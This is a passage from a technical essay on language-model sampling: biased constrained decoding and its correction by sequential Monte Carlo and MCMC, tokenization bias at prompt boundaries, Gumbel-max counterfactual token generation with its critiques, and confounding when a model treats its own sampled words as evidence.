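| 100 | 1/2 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

In general, if $Z_t(x)$ is the total probability of the permitted tokens at step $t$ of a valid text $x$, masking produces that text with probability

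$$q(x)=\frac{p(x)}{\prod_t Z_t(x)}$$

Conditioning would divide the probability of every valid text by the same number, $P(C)$, but masking divides it by a number that depends on the text. As a result, texts are sampled too often if the mask removed a lot of probability while they were being generated.

The error grows with the number of forced steps. In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), a grammar allows only 00000 and the five-digit binary strings that begin with 1. All 17 strings should be equally likely, but masking produces 00000 half the time.

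*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar failure in code completion. A model was given a function that should compute the rank of a matrix with version 2.0 of the software library PyTorch. Its most likely completion, with a probability of 57.44 per cent, was `matrix_rank`, a name that the library no longer supports. The correct modern name, `linalg.matrix_rank`, had 19.21 per cent, and `matrix_power`, which does something else, had 0.20 per cent. Under masking, `matrix_power` rose to 57.70 per cent. The software allowed the token "matrix" because some valid names begin with it, and blocked "rank" only after the model had generated "matrix". The most likely valid continuation was then "power".

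A mask can also lead the model into a dead end. Lipkin and colleagues repeat an example from earlier work in which no word may have more than five letters. A model writing about interest rates gets as far as "a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule, and then has no sensible way to continue. Dang and colleagues point out that a model writing JSON can keep opening brackets, each one permitted, until it reaches the length limit without having closed any.

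### Correcting the mix during generation

Sequential Monte Carlo applies the weights from the table while the texts are still being generated. It runs many partial texts, called particles, side by side, and repeats three operations. First, it extends each particle by one token drawn from the proposal, which is often the masked distribution. Second, it multiplies each particle's weight by the correction for that step, which for masking is $Z_t$. Third, it resamples the particles, so that those with low weights tend to disappear and those with high weights get copied.

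With 1,000 particles in the three-digit example, about 500 begin with 0 and 500 with 1. Those that begin with 1 must continue with 0, so at the second digit each of their weights falls to 1/2. The total weight is now about 750, split equally among 00, 01 and 10, and resampling makes these three prefixes equally common. The third digit halves every weight, which leaves the proportions unchanged, so the final strings are equally common apart from random variation.

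Resampling can only choose among the openings the particles already contain. If the decisive evidence comes late, a few particles may receive nearly all the weight, and the finished texts will mostly share a few openings. The method approaches the conditioned distribution as the number of particles grows, but Dang and colleagues stress that how quickly it does so depends heavily on the proposal.

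The weights themselves can be expensive. To compute $Z_t$ exactly, the software has to check every token in the vocabulary, which may take far too long if each check means running a program. Lipkin and colleagues avoid this by drawing a token and checking only that one. If it's forbidden, they cross it out and draw again. The result has the same distribution as masking, and typically takes two or three checks. To estimate $Z_t$, they continue crossing out and drawing until a permitted token comes up for the second time, then compute

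$$\hat Z=\frac{1-\psi}{n+1}$$

where $\psi$ is the total probability of the tokens crossed out before the first permitted one, and $n$ is the number crossed out altogether. If there is one permitted token with probability 0.3 and one forbidden token with 0.7, the estimate is 1, 0.5 or 0.15 depending on the draws, and its average is exactly 0.3. Sequential Monte Carlo remains valid with estimates that are right on average.

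They compared this with two simpler methods on five tasks, using versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the average score on each task and, in brackets, the seconds per example.

| Task | Masked distribution, one run | Rejection, ten runs | Sequential Monte Carlo, five particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 0.569 (1.1) | 0.600 (2.8) | 0.608 (5.3) |
| JSON documents | 0.781 (3.8) | 0.845 (6.2) | 0.903 (10.5) |
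| Formal description of a goal | 0.180 (0.8) | 0.205 (4.6) | 0.528 (2.6) |
| Drug-like molecules | 0.568 (0.6) | 0.539 (2.0) | 0.568 (1.5) |
| Strings matching a pattern | 0.993 (0.1) | 0.781 (0.3) | 0.990 (0.4) |

The correction nearly tripled the score for goal descriptions. For database queries, it scored almost the same as rejection and took about twice as long. The JSON score measures only whether a document is valid, so the gain there comes from avoiding and discarding failed documents. It doesn't measure whether the valid ones occur in the right proportions.

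### Rewriting finished texts

Markov chain Monte Carlo starts from a complete valid text and changes it repeatedly. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues get their first text by masking. They then choose a position in it, keep everything before that position, and generate a new ending with the mask on. The program either accepts the new text or keeps the old one, and repeats the procedure for a set number of steps. If $w$ is the current text, $w'$ the new one, and $q(w'\mid w)$ the probability of proposing $w'$ from $w$, the acceptance probability is

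$$\min\left\{1,\;\frac{p(w')\,q(w\mid w')}{p(w)\,q(w'\mid w)}\right\}$$

This is the Metropolis–Hastings rule. It uses only the ratio of the two texts' probabilities, so the unknown $P(C)$ cancels. The rule accepts a text less often if masking produces it too often, because that text has a high proposal probability.

In the three-digit example, suppose every proposal is a completely new masked string. The sampler always accepts a move from 100 to 001 or 010, and accepts a move in the other direction half the time. The probability of 100 starts at 1/2, falls to 3/8 after one step and 11/32 after two, and approaches 1/3.

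They tested three ways of choosing the position on grammar-constrained programming problems. After ten steps, all three had a lower measured divergence than masking, by average factors of 2.1 to 5.1. The measure includes an unknown constant for each problem, so these aren't ratios of the true distances. The best method discarded the whole text and started again.

They also used the texts for fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it many varied inputs. For each method they generated 100 starting inputs and ran a standard fuzzer five times, for an hour each. With ten-step chains, the best version reached 33.7 per cent of the branches in SQLite's code, against 28.3 per cent with masking. In an XML parser the figures were 12.8 and 10.7 per cent. Among the three versions, those that diverged more from the conditioned distribution covered more code, although the differences were small. A fuzzer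 benefits from variety, and sampling in the model's own proportions may not be the best way to get it.

AdapTrack can revise a text before it's finished. For each prefix it has tried, it estimates the chance that the text can still become valid. The estimate starts at one and falls as AdapTrack discovers forbidden continuations. When an estimate falls, it reconsiders its earlier choices. In the matrix example, blocking "rank" lowers the proper probability of "matrix" from 60.46 to 0.55 per cent, so AdapTrack keeps "matrix" with a probability of just under 1 per cent and otherwise backs up and tries something else. It treats unexplored branches as fully valid, and Li and colleagues prove their guarantee only for the texts explored so far.

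One test of AdapTrack, designed to bring out the problem, used 419 function names from the machine-learning library TensorFlow, all of which had gained a longer prefix in version 2. With the model Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, ordinary generation gave the correct version 2 name 7.2 per cent of the time, masking 18.4 per cent and AdapTrack 54.9 per cent. On 1,000 real files from GitHub that use the same functions, the figures were 21.7, 35.6 and 49.3 per cent.

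The effect was much smaller on HumanEval, a general set of programming exercises. The same model solved 65.4 per cent without constraints, 64.2 per cent when a mask enforced correct data types, and 69.2 per cent with AdapTrack. On MBPP, another set of exercises, some models did worse with AdapTrack than without any constraint. Li and colleagues attribute this to a type checker that rejects some correct programs.

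### Estimating the lookahead

The other approach is to approximate the lookahead term, so that fewer texts go wrong. Dang and colleagues do this in two stages. They first write the constraint as a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states that reads the text one token at a time. Working backwards from the final position, the program finds which states still allow a valid ending within the length limit, and masks tokens that lead to any other state. Every output that reaches the end is then guaranteed to be valid.

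The constraint is still a yes-or-no test. A hidden Markov model, trained on two million samples from the language model, estimates how likely a valid ending is. Like the machine that runs the test, it has a limited number of states, and its future depends only on its current state. The program can therefore compute reusable partial sums, which a language model doesn't provide: it calculates the probability of a valid ending once for each combination of states in the two machines and uses it for every text that reaches that combination.

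The hidden Markov model crudely imitates the language model, but it doesn't have to be accurate, because the results serve as a proposal for sequential Monte Carlo and the weights correct its errors. On a JSON function-calling task with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest version reached 70.5 per cent accuracy with 4 particles, while ordinary masking reached 69.7 per cent with 16. However, the largest version took more than nine times as long per token as ordinary masking. Compared with unconstrained generation, ordinary masking took 1.08 times as long, the mask with a length limit 1.10 times, and the versions with a hidden Markov model between 3.1 and 10.2 times.

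In this task, with 16 particles, ordinary masking left 4.6 per cent of the JSON outputs invalid, while the length-limited mask, the change that needs less computation, left none. A separate test on database queries shows why the correction matters. With a single particle, which leaves nothing to resample, the hidden Markov model reduced accuracy to 56.2 per cent, compared with 59.8 for masking. With 8 particles, it raised accuracy to 69.1 per cent, compared with 67.2 for masking.

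For each sentence the model generates, Ahmed and colleagues build a simpler approximate distribution centred on it, in which the tokens are independent of one another. A program can condition this distribution on the constraint exactly. They then draw new sentences from the conditioned distribution, weight them by their probability under the language model, and resample. Dang and colleagues also mention systems such as FUDGE and NADO, which train a second network to predict whether a partial text will turn out as desired. These systems can handle conditions that no automaton can express, but they don't guarantee that the finished text satisfies the condition.

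### When the bias does no harm

Masking gives exactly the conditioned distribution when the product of the $Z_t$ is the same for every valid text. If the rule for the three digits were that the last one must be 1, the mask would remove half the probability at the last step whatever came before, and each of the four valid strings would get 1/4, its conditional probability. Forcing and conditioning agree here because 1 is equally likely after every prefix.

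The bias is also small when the model nearly always follows the rule anyway. Masking never makes a valid text less likely than in ordinary output, because it divides token probabilities by numbers no greater than one. Conditioning multiplies the probability of each valid text by $1/P(C)$. So if the model already produces valid text 99 per cent of the time, masking gives each valid text at least 99 per cent of its correct probability, and the total misplaced probability is at most one percentage point.

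In other cases the bias exists but matters little for the application. Lipkin and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement on molecules and patterns to those tasks' exact masks, which allow a token only if some valid ending remains. An exact mask prevents dead ends but can still give the wrong proportions, as it does in the three-digit example. However, the pattern task is scored only on whether the string matches, which an exact mask almost guarantees. Someone who needs one valid string has little reason to correct the bias, unlike someone who wants to estimate how often the model would choose each valid string.

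### Prompts that end in mid-word

Forcing tokens and conditioning on them are the same for a prompt, because it comes at the start of the text. But people type prompts as characters, which a program called a tokenizer splits into tokens by fixed rules. A different split of the same characters would give the model a different input, so conditioning on a string of characters isn't the same as forcing one particular split of it.

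*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "Hello wor". The tokenizer splits it into "Hello" and " wor", so the obvious next token is "ld". But adding the first three letters of "world" to the prompt makes the model OLMo2-1B far less likely to complete the word. It gives the single token " world" a probability of 0.03 after "Hello", but gives "ld" a probability of only about 0.0005 after "Hello wor".

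The model makes this prediction because the tokenizer always turns " world" into one token, so the model never saw " wor" followed by "ld" in training. The token " wor" is therefore good evidence that the word is not "world". That inference is correct for text tokenized with its words intact, but the user's prompt ended in the middle of a word.

A minimal case in *Understanding and Mitigating Tokenization Bias in Language Models* (2024) shows that better training wouldn't help. A random source produces the letters A and B, and the tokenizer merges two As into one token whenever it can. A single A token can then occur only when the next letter is B. After that token, a perfectly trained model predicts B with certainty, even if the source often writes a second A. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) defines tokenization bias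 as any such difference between the next byte's probability given the text so far and its probability given the tokens for that text. (A byte is the unit in which computers store text, and an English letter takes up one.)

English prompts mostly avoid the problem because tokenizers don't merge across the space before a word. A prompt that ends with a complete word and no trailing space will usually end at a token boundary. This is less reliable in other kinds of text. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared seven tokenizers in *Are you going to finish that?* and found that 14 to 25 per cent of word boundaries in Chinese Wikipedia fell inside a token. The range was 3 to 38 per cent for boundaries between the parts of German compound words. In code, more than half of the boundaries after punctuation marks fell inside a token for every tokenizer except Gemma's.

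To measure the damage, they asked models to repeat a sentence and supplied the beginning of the answer, cut off at a word boundary that fell in the middle of a token. The prompt contained the correct continuation, so the models only had to copy it. Accuracy fell by 60 to 95 per cent compared with prompts cut at the preceding token boundary, and larger models were no better and often worse. Because the task has only one right answer, the cause of the errors is clear, but in freer writing a model can often find another acceptable continuation.

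A common remedy, token healing, removes the last token or so from the prompt and has the model rewrite that part under a mask that requires the new tokens to match the removed characters. It's an approximation, partly because it may remove too few tokens. Xu and colleagues give the example of "natural language processin", whose last two tokens are " process" and "in". If we remove only "in", the model still can't write the single token " processing". Healing also has the same bias as masking when it has to match the removed text over several steps. In Xu and colleagues' copying test, healing had mixed results, while an exact method brought accuracy to 100 per cent.

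The exact method, by Hayase and colleagues, conditions on the prompt's text, which several token sequences can match. It lists every sequence the tokenizer could produce that covers the prompt, where only the last token may extend past the prompt's end. For "Hello wor", one such sequence is "Hello" followed by " world". The method computes the model's probability for each sequence, samples one in proportion to these probabilities, and lets the model continue normally. This applies Bayes' rule to the possible token sequences instead of the prefixes.

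In the paper's tests, a method that considered every covering sequence, including those the tokenizer would never produce, would have needed about $10^{30}$ tokens of computation. Leaving those sequences out keeps the computation small, because the split of everything except the last few characters is already fixed. This approach needed an average of 0.72 extra tokens on top of 23.5, compared with 2.09 extra tokens for the best earlier exact method.

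These methods are exact only if the model never writes a sequence that its tokenizer wouldn't produce, and models occasionally do. Including those sequences requires summing the probabilities of all the ways to split a string into tokens. The number of splits grows exponentially with the string's length, and computing the sum is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known or expected. In *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization*, Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues (2025) found that the tokenizer's own split usually has most of the probability, and much of the rest belongs to splits that differ from it in a single token. They also found that the standard estimate, importance sampling with a masked model as the proposal, was often much too low. One likely reason is that masking changes how the splits rank, so the samples include too many that are improbable under the original model.

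## What would this text have been if one token had been different?

We use conditioning and forcing to study many texts at once. But sometimes a person has just one text, such as the diary entry "It was rainy. I left home with my hat. When I got back, my shoes were wet." They may want to know whether the shoes would have stayed dry if the entry had said "umbrella" instead of "hat".

Neither conditioning on "umbrella" nor forcing it can tell us, because the counterfactual has to keep the random numbers of this particular run.

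Counterfactuals are the third layer of Pearl's hierarchy, above observations and interventions. A language model's probabilities are enough to work out what happens when we force a token, but not what would have happened in a particular run if one token had been different, because they don't specify how the sampler turns random numbers into tokens.

### Replaying a run with the same noise

In 2024, two groups independently proposed the same way to fill this gap, known as the Gumbel-max construction: Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, and Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*. At each position, the sampler draws a separate random number, the noise, for every token in the vocabulary. It adds this to the token's log-probability and picks the token with the highest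 total:

$$x_t=\arg\max_{v}\big[\log p(v\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})+U_{t,v}\big]$$

The noise $U_{t,v}$ follows a Gumbel distribution, which a program can sample by drawing a random number $R$ between 0 and 1 and computing $-\log(-\log R)$. With this noise, each token wins with exactly the probability the model assigns it, so the construction doesn't change the distribution of the model's ordinary output.

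Suppose only three tokens can follow "my shoes were". On a rainy day with a hat, the model gives "wet" a probability of 0.8, "muddy" 0.1 and "dry" 0.1. With an umbrella, the probabilities are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. One run might look like this:

| | wet | muddy | dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability after "hat" | −0.22 | −2.30 | −2.30 |
| Noise | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Total after "hat" | −0.02 | −1.80 | −1.30 |
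| Log-probability after "umbrella" | −0.51 | −2.30 | −1.20 |
| Total after "umbrella", same noise | −0.31 | −1.80 | −0.20 |

With the hat, "wet" has the highest total. With the umbrella and the same noise, "dry" has the highest total by a small margin, so in this run the umbrella would have kept the shoes dry. If the noise for "wet" had been 0.40, the shoes would have been wet with either one.

The program then moves to the next position, gives the network the new text, and reuses the noise from that position in the original run. If the probabilities there have barely changed, it will probably choose the same token again. But the noise is tied to position, so once the new text is a token longer than the original, the program chooses each word using the noise drawn for its neighbour. The two texts can then diverge quickly.

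Keeping all the noise would mean storing a number for every token in the vocabulary at every position. Chatzi and colleagues instead store the state of the random number generator at each position and recreate the noise from it. Restarting with the same random seed wouldn't work, because a program that picks up in the middle of a text would begin with the random numbers that originally chose the first few tokens.

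### Working out the noise from the text

If nobody kept the noise, we can still infer something about it. The word "wet" tells us that its total was higher than the other two. Ravfogel and colleagues give a procedure for drawing noise at random from all the values that fit the observed text:

1. Draw the winning total from a Gumbel distribution.
2. Draw a total for each of the other tokens from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's log-probability, allowing only values below the winning total.
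3. Subtract each token's log-probability from its total. What remains is the noise.

If the totals are −0.02, −1.80 and −1.30, the subtraction gives the noise in the table. Another draw would give different noise that fits the text equally well, so a single text has a distribution of counterfactuals. For the entry with wet shoes, the shoes in the umbrella version are wet with probability 75 per cent, dry with 23 per cent and muddy with 2 per cent. Forcing "umbrella" with fresh noise gives 60 per cent for wet, 30 for dry and 10 for muddy. The probabilities differ because the original "wet" is evidence that the noise favoured that word.

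This method uses both of the operations we have been comparing. It conditions first, on the whole observed text, to learn about the noise. Then it intervenes, by changing the token and replaying the rest. If $u$ is all the noise in the run, $a'$ the new token and $y'$ the new continuation, the counterfactual distribution is

$$P(y'\mid h,a,y;\,do(a'))=\Pr_{u\sim p(u\mid h,a,y)}\big[\text{replay}(h,a',u)=y'\big]$$

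The order matters because forcing "umbrella" first and then conditioning on wet shoes would give us only entries in which the shoes were wet despite the umbrella.

Averaging the counterfactuals over all the original runs gives the same result as forcing. Of the rainy entries with a hat, 80 per cent have wet shoes, and three quarters of those would still have wet shoes with an umbrella instead. Entries with dry or muddy shoes never switch to wet ones in this example. So 60 per cent of the entries would have wet shoes with an umbrella, as before.

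They never switch because of a property called counterfactual stability. Under the Gumbel-max construction, another token can replace the original one only if its probability has grown by a larger factor than the original's. The umbrella triples the probability of "dry", leaves "muddy" unchanged and multiplies "wet" by 0.75. An entry that originally had dry shoes therefore keeps them, and one with muddy shoes can change only to dry.

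### Changing a word in the model's own output

Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B-Instruct write a short fantasy story about Captain Lyra, who searches for a legendary island. They changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence. With fresh noise, the story diverged within a few words. With the original noise, it stayed the same until the captain sighted the island, but then Maeve got back her lost love instead of losing everything. Deleting the word "trusty" from her ship's description changed only the last few words of the story.

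In a larger test, they had Llama and a second model, Ministral-8B-Instruct, answer 2,000 questions from real conversations with chatbots. In each answer, they replaced one random token from the first half and, separately, one from the second half, taking each replacement from the model's own likely alternatives. They regenerated the rest of each answer with the original noise and with fresh noise, then measured the edit distance from the original, adjusted for length. Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other.

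The versions with the original noise were closer to the original answers for both models. This was also true when the sampler first removed unlikely tokens, a common practice that can break counterfactual stability. Since shared noise favours the same tokens by design, the result is only weak evidence about how the models represent the world. But the similarity did persist in real answers, where one early difference could have changed everything after it.

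They also used the method to look for bias. Each model generated census records of fictional people, listing age, sex, citizenship, race, ethnicity, marital status, number of children, occupation, income and education in that order. After removing Llama's records with zero income, they had 114 people from Llama and 158 from Ministral. They then changed a person's sex and replayed the record in two ways. The first let everything after sex change, including occupation, while the second kept the other details before income and replayed only from income onward.

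Most of the men in Llama's records would have earned the same or less if they had been women, and most of the women would have earned the same or more if they had been men. The changes were moderate, and varied more when the person's occupation could change too. But the men and women in the original records had the same median income, so comparing the two groups, which is conditioning, would have suggested no difference.

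In Ministral's records, Native Americans and Native Hawaiians would have had more education if they had belonged to any other race, and Asian Americans would have had less. Changing Asian Americans' race to Black also shifted their jobs from science and technology towards the humanities.

Forcing the other sex after each person's own opening would give the same average change in income even with fresh noise instead of the original noise, given enough repetitions. But the claim that *most* people's income would have stayed the same or moved in one direction depends on pairing each person with one counterfactual version, so another way of using the randomness could give a different proportion.

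### Changing the model instead of the text

Ravfogel and colleagues modified the network and regenerated its text using the original sampling noise. Developers have several techniques for changing one aspect of a model's behaviour, and want everything else to stay the same. This is hard to check with ordinary sampling, because two continuations from the same unmodified model already differ. With the original noise, an unmodified model reproduces its text exactly, so any difference must come from the modification.

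They tested GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b with three kinds of modification. They used MEMIT, which edits some of the network's weights to change a particular fact, to make one model place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris and another place koalas in New Zealand instead of Australia. They used steering, which shifts the numbers inside the network as it runs, to try to make one model more truthful and to change the gender of people in biographies. The third modification was instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests.

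For each pair of models, the prompts were the first five words of each of 500 random Wikipedia sentences, and the original model wrote up to 25 more tokens. Few of these texts were related to the modifications. MEMIT had the smallest side effects, but even its texts had an edit distance of 10 to 15 per cent from the originals. After instruction tuning, a sentence about an Egyptian weightlifter became one about a squash player.

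Edit distance can exaggerate such changes. If a modification changes the token chosen at one position, every later token depends on a different history, even if the modification has no further direct effect. The figures measure how much the final texts differ, which matters to a user, but not how much the model's probabilities changed at each step.

They also examined 75 sentences in which the original GPT2-XL placed the Louvre in Paris. After the edit, 54.6 per cent of the counterfactual versions placed it in Rome and 45.4 per cent kept it in Paris. Other details also changed. In one sentence, the museum's founding moved from 1308 to 1108 and its founder became a pope. They had selected sentences where the noise led to "Paris", and replaying that noise makes the word more likely to appear again, so the 45.4 per cent doesn't measure how often the edited model writes "Paris" in new text.

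### Other samplers, other counterfactuals

The Gumbel-max construction isn't the only way to sample from a model's probabilities. A simpler sampler lines the tokens up in a fixed order, gives each a stretch of the interval from 0 to 1 equal to its probability, and picks the token where a single random number falls. The order makes no difference to the tokens' probabilities, but it does affect the counterfactuals. For the entry with wet shoes, the umbrella version has these probabilities:

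| Sampler | wet | muddy | dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel noise | 75% | 2% | 23% |
| One number, order wet–muddy–dry | 75% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| One number, order wet–dry–muddy | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Fresh randomness | 60% | 10% | 30% |

Every row gives 60, 10 and 30 per cent when averaged over all the original runs. We could not determine which row is right from any amount of ordinary or forced text.

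In all of the first three rows, the shoes stay wet in 75 per cent of cases, but this isn't guaranteed either. The model's probabilities only limit the figure to between 50 and 75 per cent. The range can be much wider. If an outcome has a probability of 0.3 before the change and 0.5 after it, the chance that it would have happened again can be anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

Both groups acknowledge the problem. Ravfogel and colleagues defend their choice with a model of human decisions that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927. In his model, each option has a fixed score, independent noise from one common distribution is added to every score, and the option with the highest total is chosen. They show that with more than two options, only Gumbel noise makes this process match a language model's probabilities, so anyone who accepts Thurstone's model gets a unique answer. But they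 say they accept it because of precedent, and nothing about a language model requires its sampler to work this way.

Another reason to prefer Gumbel noise is its counterfactual stability, which rules out changes that seem to have no cause, though other constructions are stable too. Chatzi and colleagues also tried the single-number sampler on the same kind of answers. Its counterfactuals were closer to the originals than text generated with fresh randomness, but less close than those from Gumbel noise. Whether closeness is desirable depends on the purpose.

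### Is it enough to run the model again?

Beckers, in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, makes the more basic objection that the Gumbel method treats a language model neither as it literally works nor as its developers intend it to work.

Taken literally, the sampler is a deterministic program that produces random-looking numbers, perhaps seeded by the computer's clock. What the model would have written then depends on such details. Beckers points out that the same change to the prompt could lead to one answer if the run took place on Tuesday and another on Wednesday. The Gumbel method avoids this by replacing the sampler with a more convenient one, while assuming the model remains the same.

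Beckers prefers to treat each token as truly random. There is then no hidden noise to carry over from one run to another. The original run tells us only that these particular tokens followed this particular history. If $x$ and $y$ are the original prompt and output, and $x^*$ is a different prompt, the probability that the model might have written $y^*$ is

$$P^*(y^*\mid x,y,x^*)=P(y^*\mid x^*)$$

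We run the model again with the new prompt. Beckers proves that this follows from his theory of nondeterministic causation, because every token depends on the whole prompt. Once the prompt changes, every later step happens under different conditions, so the original output is no evidence of what any of those steps would have produced. His proof covers changed prompts, but the same reasoning applies to a token in the middle of a text if we treat everything up to and including that token as the prompt. We then get the counterfactual by forcing the new token after the original prefix and sampling the rest with fresh randomness. For the wet shoes, this gives the last row of the table.

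One practical advantage is that this works with commercial models whose samplers are inaccessible. It also suits a common kind of explanation, which looks for a small change to the input that would have made the output very different, because a method biased towards the original output makes such changes harder to find.

Beckers accepts that some uses call for closeness, and for these he suggests imposing counterfactual stability directly, by ruling out the tokens it forbids and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. He argues that the Gumbel construction goes further and favors some of the remaining outcomes over others. In an example he takes from earlier work, three outcomes have probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the middle one occurs. A change then makes that outcome impossible and gives the other two probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. The Gumbel method gives them 0.35 and 0.65, although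 Beckers sees nothing in the observation to justify the shift. The Gumbel construction does provide a reason for it, but the reason applies only if the sampler really works as the construction describes. Neither of the two outcomes was selected the first time, so neither is likely to have had exceptionally high noise, and the difference in their probabilities therefore has more effect on which one is selected.

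His alternative also has a drawback. In the diary, imposing stability directly leaves the probabilities for entries that originally had wet shoes at 60 per cent wet, 10 per cent muddy and 30 per cent dry. It turns muddy shoes into dry ones three times in four, and leaves dry shoes dry. Averaged over the original entries, only 48 per cent of the umbrella versions have wet shoes, while forcing gives 60 per cent. The Gumbel method and running the model again both avoid this discrepancy.

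The objection that the Gumbel method misreads the model is weaker when a program actually uses Gumbel noise and records it. Replaying the run is then an experiment on that program, and its result is a fact. The objection is stronger when we infer noise for a text that some other sampler produced. When the sampler always chooses the most likely token, there is no randomness to keep, so both approaches give the same answer.

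### When the same token means something else

Even with the right noise, repeating a token may not preserve its meaning. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi et al., 2025) describes a text adventure in which a model sees a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. If we replay the same noise in a scenario where the model meets a lion in the jungle instead, "2" becomes more likely again, but option 2 is now to face the lion. The replay therefore makes a courageous action more likely, even though the original choice suggested caution.

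Their method adds a variable for the meaning of the action, such as cautious or courageous. It infers the noise behind the observed meaning, uses that noise to find how likely each meaning is in the new situation, and then samples an action that fits. Actions with the same meaning keep the relative probabilities the model gives them. The method therefore conditions twice, first on the meaning observed in the original situation and then on the meaning predicted for the new one. It needs only samples from the model, but it may need many.

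In one test, Pona and colleagues steered GPT2-XL from male towards female biographies and checked whether the person's most likely profession changed. It did in 4 per cent of 250 biographies with their method and 40 per cent with token replay. In another test, they changed the last token of a prompt taken from Reddit comments. The emotion of the continuation changed in 2 per cent of cases with their method and 32 per cent with token replay. For Llama-3.2-1B, the figures were 5 and 37 per cent.

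The method produces part of these gaps itself, because it uses the same profession and emotion labels to keep the meaning stable. When another language model chose the categories, the gaps were smaller, with changes in 12 per cent of the biographies against 38 per cent. Holding the profession steady would also hide bias from a user checking for it, for example when steering a biography towards women turns a surgeon into a nurse.

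### Which questions need a counterfactual?

Most practical questions about changing a token don't require a counterfactual. By forcing "umbrella", we can estimate how often shoes are wet in rainy entries after that word, and how much the word changes that rate on average. Forcing is also enough to find the range of endings that could follow one particular opening. Changing a step in a model's reasoning and resampling the rest with fresh randomness is an intervention, though researchers often call the result counterfactual.

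Shared noise can still reduce the number of runs needed to estimate an average. Suppose the umbrella lowers the rate of wet shoes by 20 percentage points, and we want to estimate that difference. With separate randomness for the hat and the umbrella, we need two and a half times as many pairs of runs as with shared Gumbel noise to get the same precision. Beckers notes that Chatzi and colleagues' group has used the same idea to compare language models with fewer samples. This use of shared noise doesn't depend on whether Gumbel noise gives the true counterfactual, because every valid pairing has the same average difference.

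We need a counterfactual to say whether one word caused the outcome of one run, or what share of individual texts would have turned out differently. But we can answer part of the question from the model's probabilities. An umbrella lowers the rate of wet shoes from 80 to 60 per cent, so at least a quarter of the entries with wet shoes must change under any sampler. We can only say which ones if we know how the sampler used its randomness, or choose a rule for it.

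## Does a language model treat its own words as evidence about the world?

When we forced "umbrella" after a sentence about the weather, the share of rainy entries stayed at 10 per cent. If the entry hasn't mentioned the weather yet, forcing the word still doesn't change the earlier words, but the model will write about rain more often afterwards, because people who write that they took an umbrella usually took it because of rain.

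Suppose the earlier figures for rain and umbrellas also hold for the human diarists whose entries the model learned from. If we force the word "umbrella", a model that has learned their habits perfectly will continue as though the probability of rain were 73.5 per cent, the same figure that conditioning on the word gives. The forced word changes the model's implicit probability of rain as much as it would if a diarist had chosen it, even though the text does not say whether it rained.

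Let $\theta$ stand for whatever the author of a text knew or intended but didn't write down. For human writing, the rules of probability give

$$p(y\mid h,a)=\sum_\theta p(y\mid\theta,h,a)\,p(\theta\mid h,a),\qquad p(\theta\mid h,a)\propto p(\theta\mid h)\,p(a\mid\theta,h)$$

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The network doesn't have to represent $\theta$ or compute the sum. Training on human text pushes its next-token probabilities towards the left-hand side, which has the same effect. A model treats a word as evidence, in this sense, if its probabilities for later words shift as the formula describes.

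*Conditioning Predictive Models* uses the term "back inference" for inferring which states of the world most likely produced a text. For example, if we learn that somebody will find buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, we can infer that the treasure was probably there yesterday. The paper presents this as a plausible description of current language models, but it also lists alternatives, including that a model is a loose collection of heuristics.

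Whether a model is right to infer rain from the word "umbrella" depends on where the word came from. A diarist who wrote it had probably looked outside. A sampler picks it using only a random number and the probabilities that the network computed from the prefix, so the word adds no information about the weather. If a person typed the word, its value as evidence depends on what that person knew. It is good evidence if they could see rain from their window, but not if they typed it as an experiment.

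### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations*, by Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind, uses a game to show how this can go wrong. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and opens it. We train a model on records of many such games. The records include which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what he knew.

In the records, the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. A perfect predictor therefore gives each box a probability of 1/2, and after either one it predicts a prize with certainty. This is right as long as the expert is playing. If we let the model play by sampling a box from its own probabilities, it still predicts a prize with certainty, but half the time the box contains the frog. The paper calls this a self-delusion. The argument rests on five premises:

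1. The expert's choice depended on a fact that the records leave out.
2. The same fact affects what happens next, so it is a confounder.
3. The model learned from the records, so its predictions after an action include whatever the expert's action revealed about the hidden fact.
4. When the model samples the action itself, it does so without access to the hidden fact, so the action reveals nothing about it.
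5. Nothing in the model's input shows whether the expert or the model chose the action.

It follows that the model will predict the world's response as if the expert had acted. The difference between this and the correct prediction comes down to one factor. If $a$ is the action and $o$ is the observation that follows it, the two ways of updating on them are

$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a),\qquad P(\theta\mid do(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

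The formula on the right leaves out $P(a\mid\theta)$, the probability that an expert who knew $\theta$ would have taken action $a$. Both formulas keep the action inside $P(o\mid\theta,a)$, because we need to know which box the player opened to learn anything from its contents.

Suppose the model opens box 1 and finds the frog. The right-hand formula gives box 2 probability 1. The other formula gives zero for both boxes, because the prize can't be in box 1, and if it were in box 2 the expert would never have opened box 1. A real network would still output some prediction, but its training data would contain no examples of this case.

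### When one word of three is the model's own

The paper applies the argument to language models with a text of three words. A person writes $x_1$, the model samples $x_2$, the person writes $x_3$, and the model has to predict the fourth word. The hidden $\theta$ is anything the person knows that the words don't state, such as an intention or a mood. The correct update is

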